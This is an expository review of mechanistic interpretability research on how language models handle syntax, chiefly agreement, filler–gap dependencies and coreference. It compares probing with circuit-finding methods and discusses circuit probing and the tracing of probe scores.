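English has several kinds of agreement, as in "these keys" (not "this keys") and "the women helped themselves" (not "herself"). Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* whether models handle these with the same parts. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they took each of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs and found the 1% of numbers in the residual stream whose size differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

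Each set of units was stable, since the units identified from two halves of the same data overlapped by 63% to 95%. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6% to 8%. A control weakens this contrast. When the researchers replaced words with others that fit the grammar but changed the meaning, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, not far below the 15% minimum between kinds of agreement.

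Their measure also uses the model's state at the last word of a complete sentence, after any error has appeared, whereas a circuit for agreement explains what happens before the verb. Ablating a phenomenon's own units lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 7.6 percentage points on average, against 1.7 for random units, so models do use them. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. The researchers did not test whether ablating the units for one kind of agreement harms another, and they call their analysis primarily correlational.

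Spanish verbs change form for nearly every person, English verbs only for the third person singular, and Chinese verbs not at all. A model that worked out agreement with language-specific parts would have to learn it separately for each language. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, which found that one attention head in Gemma-2B carries grammatical number in both English and Spanish. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 57 languages in a version of Gemma and found that languages with more similar syntax share more units for subject–verb agreement. English and Russian shared about 10% of their agreement units, and English and Chinese about 2%.

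Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied attention heads rather than units. They gave models from five families prompts in 29 languages of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", and compared them with prompts that had another pronoun. For each head, they measured how much copying its output from one prompt into the other restored the correct verb ending. They then mapped the important heads for each language and correlated the maps within each model.

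The maps were much more alike for two languages that mark agreement than for one that does and one that does not. English resembled both groups. In the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending, its map moved toward those of the languages with full conjugation. This comparison keeps the language and the model the same, so it is the study's best evidence that which heads a model uses depends more on whether it must produce an ending than on which language it is processing.

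Gidi and colleagues also report that heads shared by two languages distribute their attention in nearly the same way, with an average similarity of about 0.93. That figure is less impressive than it looks because each distribution has only three entries (the pronoun, the verb's dictionary form and everything else), and "everything else" receives over two thirds of the attention in every group. Their prompts also make agreement easier than in ordinary sentences, because the subject is a pronoun directly before the verb and there is no attractor. The study therefore concerns how models produce the right ending once the subject is obvious.

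### Filler–gap dependencies

In "What did Brett find?", "what" is the object of "find". English objects normally follow the verb, as in "Brett found the keys", but here the position after "find" is empty. Linguists call the word at the front a filler, the empty position a gap, and the link between them a filler–gap dependency. Like agreement, this dependency can span any number of words. For agreement, a model has to use the subject to predict the verb's form, whereas here it has to use the filler to predict what follows the verb. After "What did Brett find", it should predict that the sentence ends or continues without an object, while "Did Brett find" still needs one.

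Fillers occur in constructions that look quite different on the surface, so they are a good test of whether a model has one mechanism or many. Boguraev and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) describes their method as distributed alignment search applied to the residual stream. The search learns a direction from all constructions but one, then tests it on the one left out. If the direction still controls the next word, the constructions share a representation. Boguraev and colleagues concluded that English filler–gap constructions do share structure. This result mainly concerns what the model encodes and uses, because the model could store the same information in the same direction for two constructions while relying on different heads to put it there.

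Kumon and Yanaka therefore copied the outputs of individual heads and MLP layers between paired sentences, a method that needs no training. They used seven constructions, four of which appear below.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | The man knows who the teacher liked (.) | The man knows that the teacher liked (her) |
| Main question | Then, who did the girl choose (?) | Then, did the girl choose (them) |
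| Cleft | It was the man that the boss scared (.) | It was clear that the boss scared (him) |
| Topicalization | Actually, the kid the guest hated (.) | Actually, the guest hated (them) |

In Pythia-1B, the same three heads, 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, stood out in all seven constructions. Early MLP layers process the filler, these heads move the information to the verb, and later MLP layers turn it into a prediction. Pairs that tested knowledge of capital cities, with a similar distance between the linked words, gave a different pattern, so the heads do not carry just any fact over that distance. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also had a mechanism shared across the constructions. The same analysis found no shared mechanism for negative polarity items such as "any". The heads that mattered there depended on whether the licensing word was "no", "if" or a superlative, perhaps because this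 rule depends on meaning as well as structure.

The evidence that different constructions share components is stronger for filler–gap dependencies than for agreement. The prepositional-phrase and relative-clause templates of Marks and colleagues both begin with "The" and the subject, so some overlap between the circuits for the two templates is expected. The filler–gap constructions begin differently, and the filler may be "who", "the man" or "the kid", so a response to one word or position cannot explain why the same heads keep appearing.

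Kumon and Yanaka also tested alignment search, the training-based method. It did well on new sentences with familiar vocabulary but poorly on sentences with new words and a new template, where copying whole outputs gave consistent results. This is a reason to distrust the exact direction that a search returns, but the three heads independently support the finding that the constructions share structure. When alignment search was applied to single heads, as Yao and colleagues did for subject–verb agreement, its results were closer to those from copying whole outputs.

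Kumon and Yanaka also reran BLiMP with the outputs of the three heads multiplied by factors from 0.8 to 1.5. Most filler–gap scores that had room to improve rose with the factor. So did subject–verb agreement scores, but only in sets with a phrase or clause between subject and verb. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the heads may help with hierarchical structure in general. The agreement study, which also used Pythia-1B, supports a connection. Yao and colleagues rank head 7.6 third for agreement in the fully trained model, with a score of 6.4%, far behind head 13.7. The two phenomena seem to share a minor part of their mechanism but to depend mainly on different components.

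Researchers have a more detailed account of agreement than of filler–gap dependencies. For agreement in Pythia-1B, they can name the neurons that detect a plural noun, the direction in which one head carries the number and the neurons that raise or lower each verb form. For filler–gap dependencies, they can name heads and layers, but they don't yet know which neurons recognize a filler or how a later layer turns its presence into a lower probability for "her". Information about the filler reaches the verb around layer 7 of 16, while most of the subject's number arrives at layer 13, possibly because a filler changes what kind of word can come next, which leaves more for later layers to work out than a choice between "is" and "are".

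Agreement and filler–gap dependencies also developed differently during training. For fillers, Kumon and Yanaka report effects that grew steadily. In embedded questions, the effect in the residual stream was close to its final level by step 4,000, but in the much rarer pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is") it was still below that level at step 10,000. Agreement was fully learned by step 2,000, but its main attention head changed afterwards.

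Neither account explains how the model connects the right two positions. In the filler–gap pairs, the gap always follows the last verb before the predicted word, so a model could succeed by detecting a filler and predicting that any verb after it lacks an object. That rule fails for "Who did the girl who liked the teacher choose?", where the first "who" is the object of "choose" and "liked" has its own object. A filler cannot be linked to a gap inside certain regions, which linguists call islands. BLiMP tests islands separately, and amplifying the three heads brought no noticeable improvement on those sets.

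## What each question leaves out, and whether they are rivals

Researchers understand agreement better than any other phenomenon, so looking only at agreement makes the field seem further along than it is. *The Grammar of Transformers* gives a broader picture, covering 3,074 separate results from 337 articles that test what transformers know about syntax. Its reviewers selected these from 636 articles available by the end of July 2025.

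### What 337 papers covered

BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT together with its variants for 58%. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles. Most studies concern part of speech, sentence structure, agreement or word order, while coreference, negation, ellipsis and filler–gap dependencies have received very little attention. Only 19% of the studies use interventions, so most of this work can at best show what models encode.

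Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information from the model's states. Of 140 studies that the reviewers class as mechanistic, 79% found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. The reviewers acknowledge that positive findings are easier to publish, but a stronger reason to discount these figures is that success rates hardly differ between phenomena, while the models' accuracy varies. On BLiMP, median accuracy is above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for island effects, quantifiers and negative polarity items. If a successful probe meant that a model had mastered a phenomenon, probes should fail more often where models do worse, and the review shows no such pattern.

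*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probing, and even causal analysis, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The review's 85% counts outcomes, so a probing study with no baselines contributes as much to it as one with strict baselines.

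The reviewers had also hoped to summarize the mechanistic papers' findings about mechanisms. They gave up because sorting the papers by method and phenomenon left groups that were too small and too varied. The 140 papers use more than 80 methods, and the review distinguishes 11 categories of phenomena, which makes at least 880 combinations. Many papers use several methods, but most combinations must still be empty or nearly so.

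Instead, the reviewers recorded how strong each paper's authors considered their evidence that the model has syntactic knowledge. This is closer to the encoding question than to the algorithm question, so the 79% is almost no evidence about which algorithms models run. The label "mechanistic" is also broad here, covering any study of a model's internal workings, and the two most common techniques in these papers are behavioral tests and probing. Better reporting would help, but circuits would still be harder to combine than accuracies, because two circuits that consist of different heads in different networks have no average.

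### Whether the algorithm question should replace the encoding question

Since so many probing results are positive and so few show what a model uses, one could argue for dropping the encoding question altogether:

1. Researchers look inside a model to explain its behavior.
2. A property encoded in the model's states helps to explain a behavior only if the model uses the property to produce it.
3. A successful probe shows that the states encode a property, but not that the model uses it.
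4. Researchers should therefore look for the model's algorithm and stop asking what its states encode.

Good evidence supports the third step. For example, recurrent networks encoded verb tense even though their task didn't require it, and small transformers trained on brackets kept their long-distance accuracy after researchers removed the directions that encoded depth.

However, this argument is a reason to add interventions to probing, not to stop asking what models encode. Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention, but researchers can intervene without knowing the complete algorithm. Lasri and colleagues combined probing with interventions to show that BERT uses grammatical number and stores it differently in nouns and verbs. They did so without identifying the attention heads that move the information.

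The first step can also be challenged, because some research aims don't involve any particular behavior. One is to compare a model with a grammatical theory. An agreement test depends on only one link of a dependency tree. In "Keys in water rust", the tree links "water" to "in", but the choice between "rust" and "rusts" doesn't test that link. A structural probe measures all the links at once. Another aim is to survey many properties. Li and Subramani's edge probes covered 200 combinations of task and model. Doing the same with circuits would require a suitable behavior for each task and a separate search in each model.

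A defender of the argument can reply that a match with a theory means little if the model doesn't rely on the matching structure. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered many dependency links even from a network with random weights, though nobody would say such a network knows grammar. The reply is strong against claims about what a model knows but weaker against surveys, which can show where an intervention would be worth trying even if they don't explain anything.

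Models can also represent something that has no visible effect on the next word. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue the report with a harmless word such as "removed". An explanation of why it chose "removed" need not include how it recognized the message as toxic, which is what someone monitoring for toxic content would want to know. That information may still affect a later word, so "the model doesn't use this property" only means that the property had no effect on the score the researchers chose. A probe can draw attention to a property whose effects nobody has yet thought to measure.

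### Whether an algorithm presupposes encoded variables

One can also argue that the algorithm question depends on the encoding question, because any claim about a model's algorithm includes claims about what its states encode. A model runs an algorithm only if some of its internal states hold the values of the algorithm's variables, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A state that holds a value also encodes it, in the sense that one can recover the value from the state.

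In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates this. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two diamonds and two smiling faces match, because the objects in each pair are the same, but two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown do not. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair are the same, does the same for the second, and compares the results. Researchers trained a neural network on this task but could not find a group of neurons that held the result for one pair. They found these results only after rotating the space of the network's states, because each result was spread over many neurons. The evidence for the algorithm therefore depended on working out how the network encoded the results.

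Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted alignment can match any algorithm to any network, and conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how models encode information. Someone who claims to have found an algorithm has therefore already assumed something about encoding, usually that it is linear.

The main objection is that the model may not use the same variables as linguists. In Pythia-1B's agreement circuit, for instance, the variable at the subject is "this noun is plural", not "the subject is plural". Davies and Khakzar discuss this problem under the heading "Probing for what?" Researchers must choose which properties to probe for without knowing in advance which ones are important for the model. Many early studies chose the stages of older language software, although there was no particular reason to think that these were the most important properties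 for a neural network.

This objection limits the argument without refuting it. A claim about an algorithm presupposes that the model encodes the algorithm's variables, but these need not be parts of speech or dependency trees. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, so researchers do not have to list the features in advance. Davies and Khakzar point out that this postpones the work, because someone must still examine the inputs that activate each feature and decide what it represents. Researchers must repeat this for every new model, layer or set of features, whereas they can reuse a labeled probing dataset.

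What a state represents can also depend on which algorithm the model runs. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for saying that a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model has an internal state with the value "singular" and predicts "is". If the model's algorithm matches the verb to the subject, this state misrepresents the number of "keys". If the algorithm matches the verb to the nearest noun, the state correctly represents the number of "cabinet". We can't tell from the state alone which algorithm the model is running.

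More evidence about a model's behavior may not settle which algorithm it runs. A model that makes the verb agree with the subject in 95% of sentences can be described as following a simple rule with errors or a complicated rule perfectly. Geiger and colleagues note that calling something an error means preferring the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Probing avoids this difficulty by using annotators' labels as the standard, so a researcher can establish that a state encodes grammatical number before knowing the algorithm. But saying what the state represents for the model requires answering both questions together.

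### What has no counterfactual pair

Circuit research needs a behavior it can score and usually a counterfactual pair of inputs, so it also leaves out the many aspects of language that provide neither. For example, "She gave Mary the book" and "She gave the book to Mary" are both grammatical, and which is better depends on what the listener already knows. There is therefore no single correct next word after "She gave". If researchers study only behaviors that come in clean pairs, their general conclusions about how models process language rest on a selected sample.

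In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked whether models use separate circuits for language and arithmetic. For each task, they extracted circuits from five models using 500 pairs of inputs, each pair consisting of an original and a version altered to change the right answer. They conclude that the two kinds of circuit are largely separate. The arithmetic tasks include calculations in digits and in words, as well as word problems. The purely linguistic tasks are subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun that fits a name ("Maria said that" should continue with "she"), and naming a category ("Roses, and other" should continue with "flower"). All three linguistic tasks require only choosing one word, so the finding may not extend to the rest of language.

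Kisako and colleagues also wanted to compare how models parse sentences and arithmetic expressions. Sentence structure alone doesn't determine a next word, so they asked the model about the structure with the prompt "The head word of the lowest constituent of the sentence 'many students study' is". The right answer is "students", and for "students often study" it is "study". This makes it possible to find a circuit for answering questions about linguistics, but a model could parse every sentence correctly and still fail because it doesn't know what a constituent is, just as most English speakers would.

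*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that tests built on minimal pairs often neglect discourse (how sentences connect) and pragmatics (what speakers mean by them). It also warns that findings from templated prompts may look more significant than they are for natural text.

Probing is also selective, because it needs annotated text. The 337 papers include little work on coreference, negation and ellipsis with any method, so a lack of counterfactual pairs cannot be the whole explanation. But needing annotations is less restrictive than needing counterfactual pairs, because annotators can mark which expressions corefer in any newspaper article, even where coreference doesn't affect the next word.

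The need for pairs may also be temporary. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons for agreement without counterfactual sentences, and Zhang and colleagues ranked attention heads using only paraphrases. These methods still need something to score, usually the probability of a next word. The argument describes current circuit research fairly well, but it doesn't show that finding an algorithm requires clean pairs.

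### Coreference as a test case

Coreference shows what each kind of work leaves out. If an edge probe for coreference beats suitable baselines, the vectors for expressions such as "Disney" and "it" contain information that separates coreferring pairs from others. This evidence covers names, pronouns and descriptions in a wide range of ordinary text.

The probe has an easier task than the model, however. The probe is given "Disney" and "it", whereas the model must search all the earlier words to find what "it" refers to. The probe may also succeed by checking whether the two expressions are compatible, for example in number and gender. "They" can refer to "characters" but not to "Disney's founder", and a classifier that used only such cues would often be right. So a successful probe doesn't show that the model has linked the two expressions, or that such a link affects its predictions.

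The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is nearly the reverse case. Wang and colleagues described a procedure and tested its steps with interventions, but the procedure doesn't need coreference. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the two occurrences of "John" refer to the same person, but the duplicate token heads respond to the repeated token. If we replace the second "John" with "he", the sentence should still continue with "Mary", but there is no repeated name for these heads to detect. A model would have to link "he" to "John" to get the answer, and the circuit doesn't explain how it could. The probe doesn't explain this either, because it covers coreference without giving a procedure.

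Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, come closer. They used beginnings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a likely continuation, and "When John saw Mary and her bike, he waved at", where it isn't. By copying states from one kind of sentence to the other, they identified three groups of attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B:

- At the last word, heads 23.12 and 23.13 attend to both Mary and the sister before a plural pronoun, but mainly to Mary before a singular one. They resemble the name movers in the indirect-object circuit.
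- Head 17.9 attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" and passes information to these later heads. When "with" replaces "and", it almost ignores the second person, and the model is also less likely to choose "them".
- Head 13.6 attends from each pronoun to its antecedent, for instance from "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary".

The last of these is the closest thing to coreference in either line of work, and it accounts for about 25% of the effect on the prediction. Dang and colleagues call it a coreference map, but the evidence that it links pronouns to antecedents comes from observing its attention pattern. The intervention shows that the head matters for choosing "them", but not that it matters because it links "he" to "John". Dang and colleagues also say they are not certain that the circuit is specific to coreference.

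The sentences show how selective circuit research is. Every person or object is a single token, all the beginnings have the same length, and the two people always appear in one phrase. "John came to the store with Mary. They bought some milk" also contains a plural pronoun with two antecedents, but it doesn't fit this design because John and Mary are in separate phrases. Researchers could use that sentence for a coreference probe once they had labeled it.

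Another study tests whether a model's variables match those of linguists. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines how models choose a pronoun for someone already mentioned. Suppose a text refers to an accountant as "she" and a customer as "he", then returns to the accountant. A model could choose the pronoun the text has tied to the accountant, the most recent pronoun, or the one stereotypically associated with accountants. Using alignment search, Trinley and colleagues found all three mechanisms active at once in several models. No single mechanism explained the models' choices, but together the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of them. That figure may be too high, since alignment search looks for the directions that best fit the hypothesis.

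Only the first of these mechanisms resembles coreference as a linguist would define it. A coreference probe could succeed on the same text without revealing that recency and stereotype also influence the pronoun. The work of Trinley and colleagues is more useful for predicting the model's mistakes, but the probe is still needed to study how models represent reference across ordinary text.

### Searching for a circuit that computes a variable

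If a probe can't tell whether a model computes the variables an algorithm needs, a natural step is to search for the part of the model that computes them. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduces a method for this. The researcher specifies one variable, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, but doesn't need a complete algorithm. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns which neurons to switch off in one attention or MLP layer, so that the layer's remaining output is similar for inputs with the same value of the variable and different for inputs with different values. It also favors keeping few neurons.

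Suppose a layer has two neurons. One outputs 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. The other outputs 5 for words related to locks and −5 for words related to furniture. The layer's output is then (1, 5) for "keys", (−1, 5) for "key" and (1, −5) for "cabinets". Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.92 for "keys" and "key" but −0.92 for "keys" and "cabinets", so the full output groups words by meaning. If we switch off the second neuron, the similarity becomes −1 for "keys" and "key" and 1 for "keys" and "cabinets", so the first neuron is the circuit for grammatical number.

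Lepori and colleagues test such a circuit by giving it one example of each value and checking whether its output for a new input is closest to its output for the example with the same value. They also switch off the circuit in the full model and observe how the model's predictions change.

Circuit probing's advantage over ordinary probes is clearest in a small transformer trained to compute $(a^2 + b) \bmod 113$. The task requires $a^2$ but not $b^2$. Linear and nonlinear probes could still read $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because anything that identifies $b$ also determines $b^2$. Circuit probing reached 54.9% for $b^2$, where chance is 50%. Removing $b^2$ from the states with the LEACE method still damaged the model for much of training, since this also removes information about $b$. Probes could read $a^2$ almost from the start of training, while the circuit for it developed gradually and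 reached over 90% accuracy before the model began to do well on new inputs.

Searching for variables can also help to choose between algorithms. Another small model learned to compute $(a^2 - b^2) \bmod 113$. It could square each number and subtract, or compute $(a + b)(a - b)$. All the probing methods found $a^2$ and $-b^2$ but neither $a + b$ nor $a - b$. The failure to find $a + b$ and $a - b$ is more informative, because a probe can get a square from the number's identity. Interchange interventions also supported the squaring algorithm.

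Lepori and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits that compute whether a subject is singular or plural, and whether the noun that a reflexive pronoun such as "themselves" refers to is singular or plural. They found circuits for both in the attention heads of layer 6. Switching off either circuit made the model much worse at the corresponding choice of verb or pronoun, even when the circuit was found using sentences with one distracting noun and tested on sentences with two. Switching off random sets of neurons of the same size had no such effect. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the method found a circuit for reflexives but not for subject–verb agreement. Lepori and colleagues caution that a failed search does not show that the model lacks the computation. The circuits they found also lie within a single layer, so they show where the model computes a variable but not how the information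 reaches that layer from the subject.

### Tracing a probe's score back through the model

Palit and colleagues start from the other end. They train a linear probe and then trace which computations produce its score. Existing methods build an attribution graph, a network of features and connections that shows how the input led to a particular next word. They replace the word's score at the end of the graph with the probe's score,

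$$S = \theta^\top x$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one position and $\theta$ is the direction that the probe reads. To make the tracing possible, they use transcoders, which approximate each MLP layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

They applied the method to probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next word, then removed either the features that occur in only one graph or those that occur in both. The table shows the Gemma-2-2B results for two of the four concepts.

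| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representation of a concept and its choice of output rely on separate mechanisms. Their results support a weaker claim. By construction, features that occur only in the probe's graph are ones the tracing method scored as unimportant for the next word, so it isn't surprising that removing them rarely changes that word. For truthfulness, the probe depends far more on the shared features than on the exclusive ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the exclusive features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

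The traces are more useful for showing what a probe responds to. For sentiment, the most informative feature was active in 87 of 100 cases and about equally strong for positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than its sentiment. The reasoning probe learned to separate questions that need several steps from questions about one fact. A feature that responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none for the single-fact questions. The probe may therefore rely partly on how the questions are worded, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

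The same problem arises with grammar, where a probe for part of speech may partly recognize individual words. Tracing a coreference probe's score for "Disney" and "it" could show whether the score depends on an attention head that links the two words or on features that mark both as singular and inanimate. Even a clear trace would show only how the model produces the information the probe reads, not whether the model uses it.
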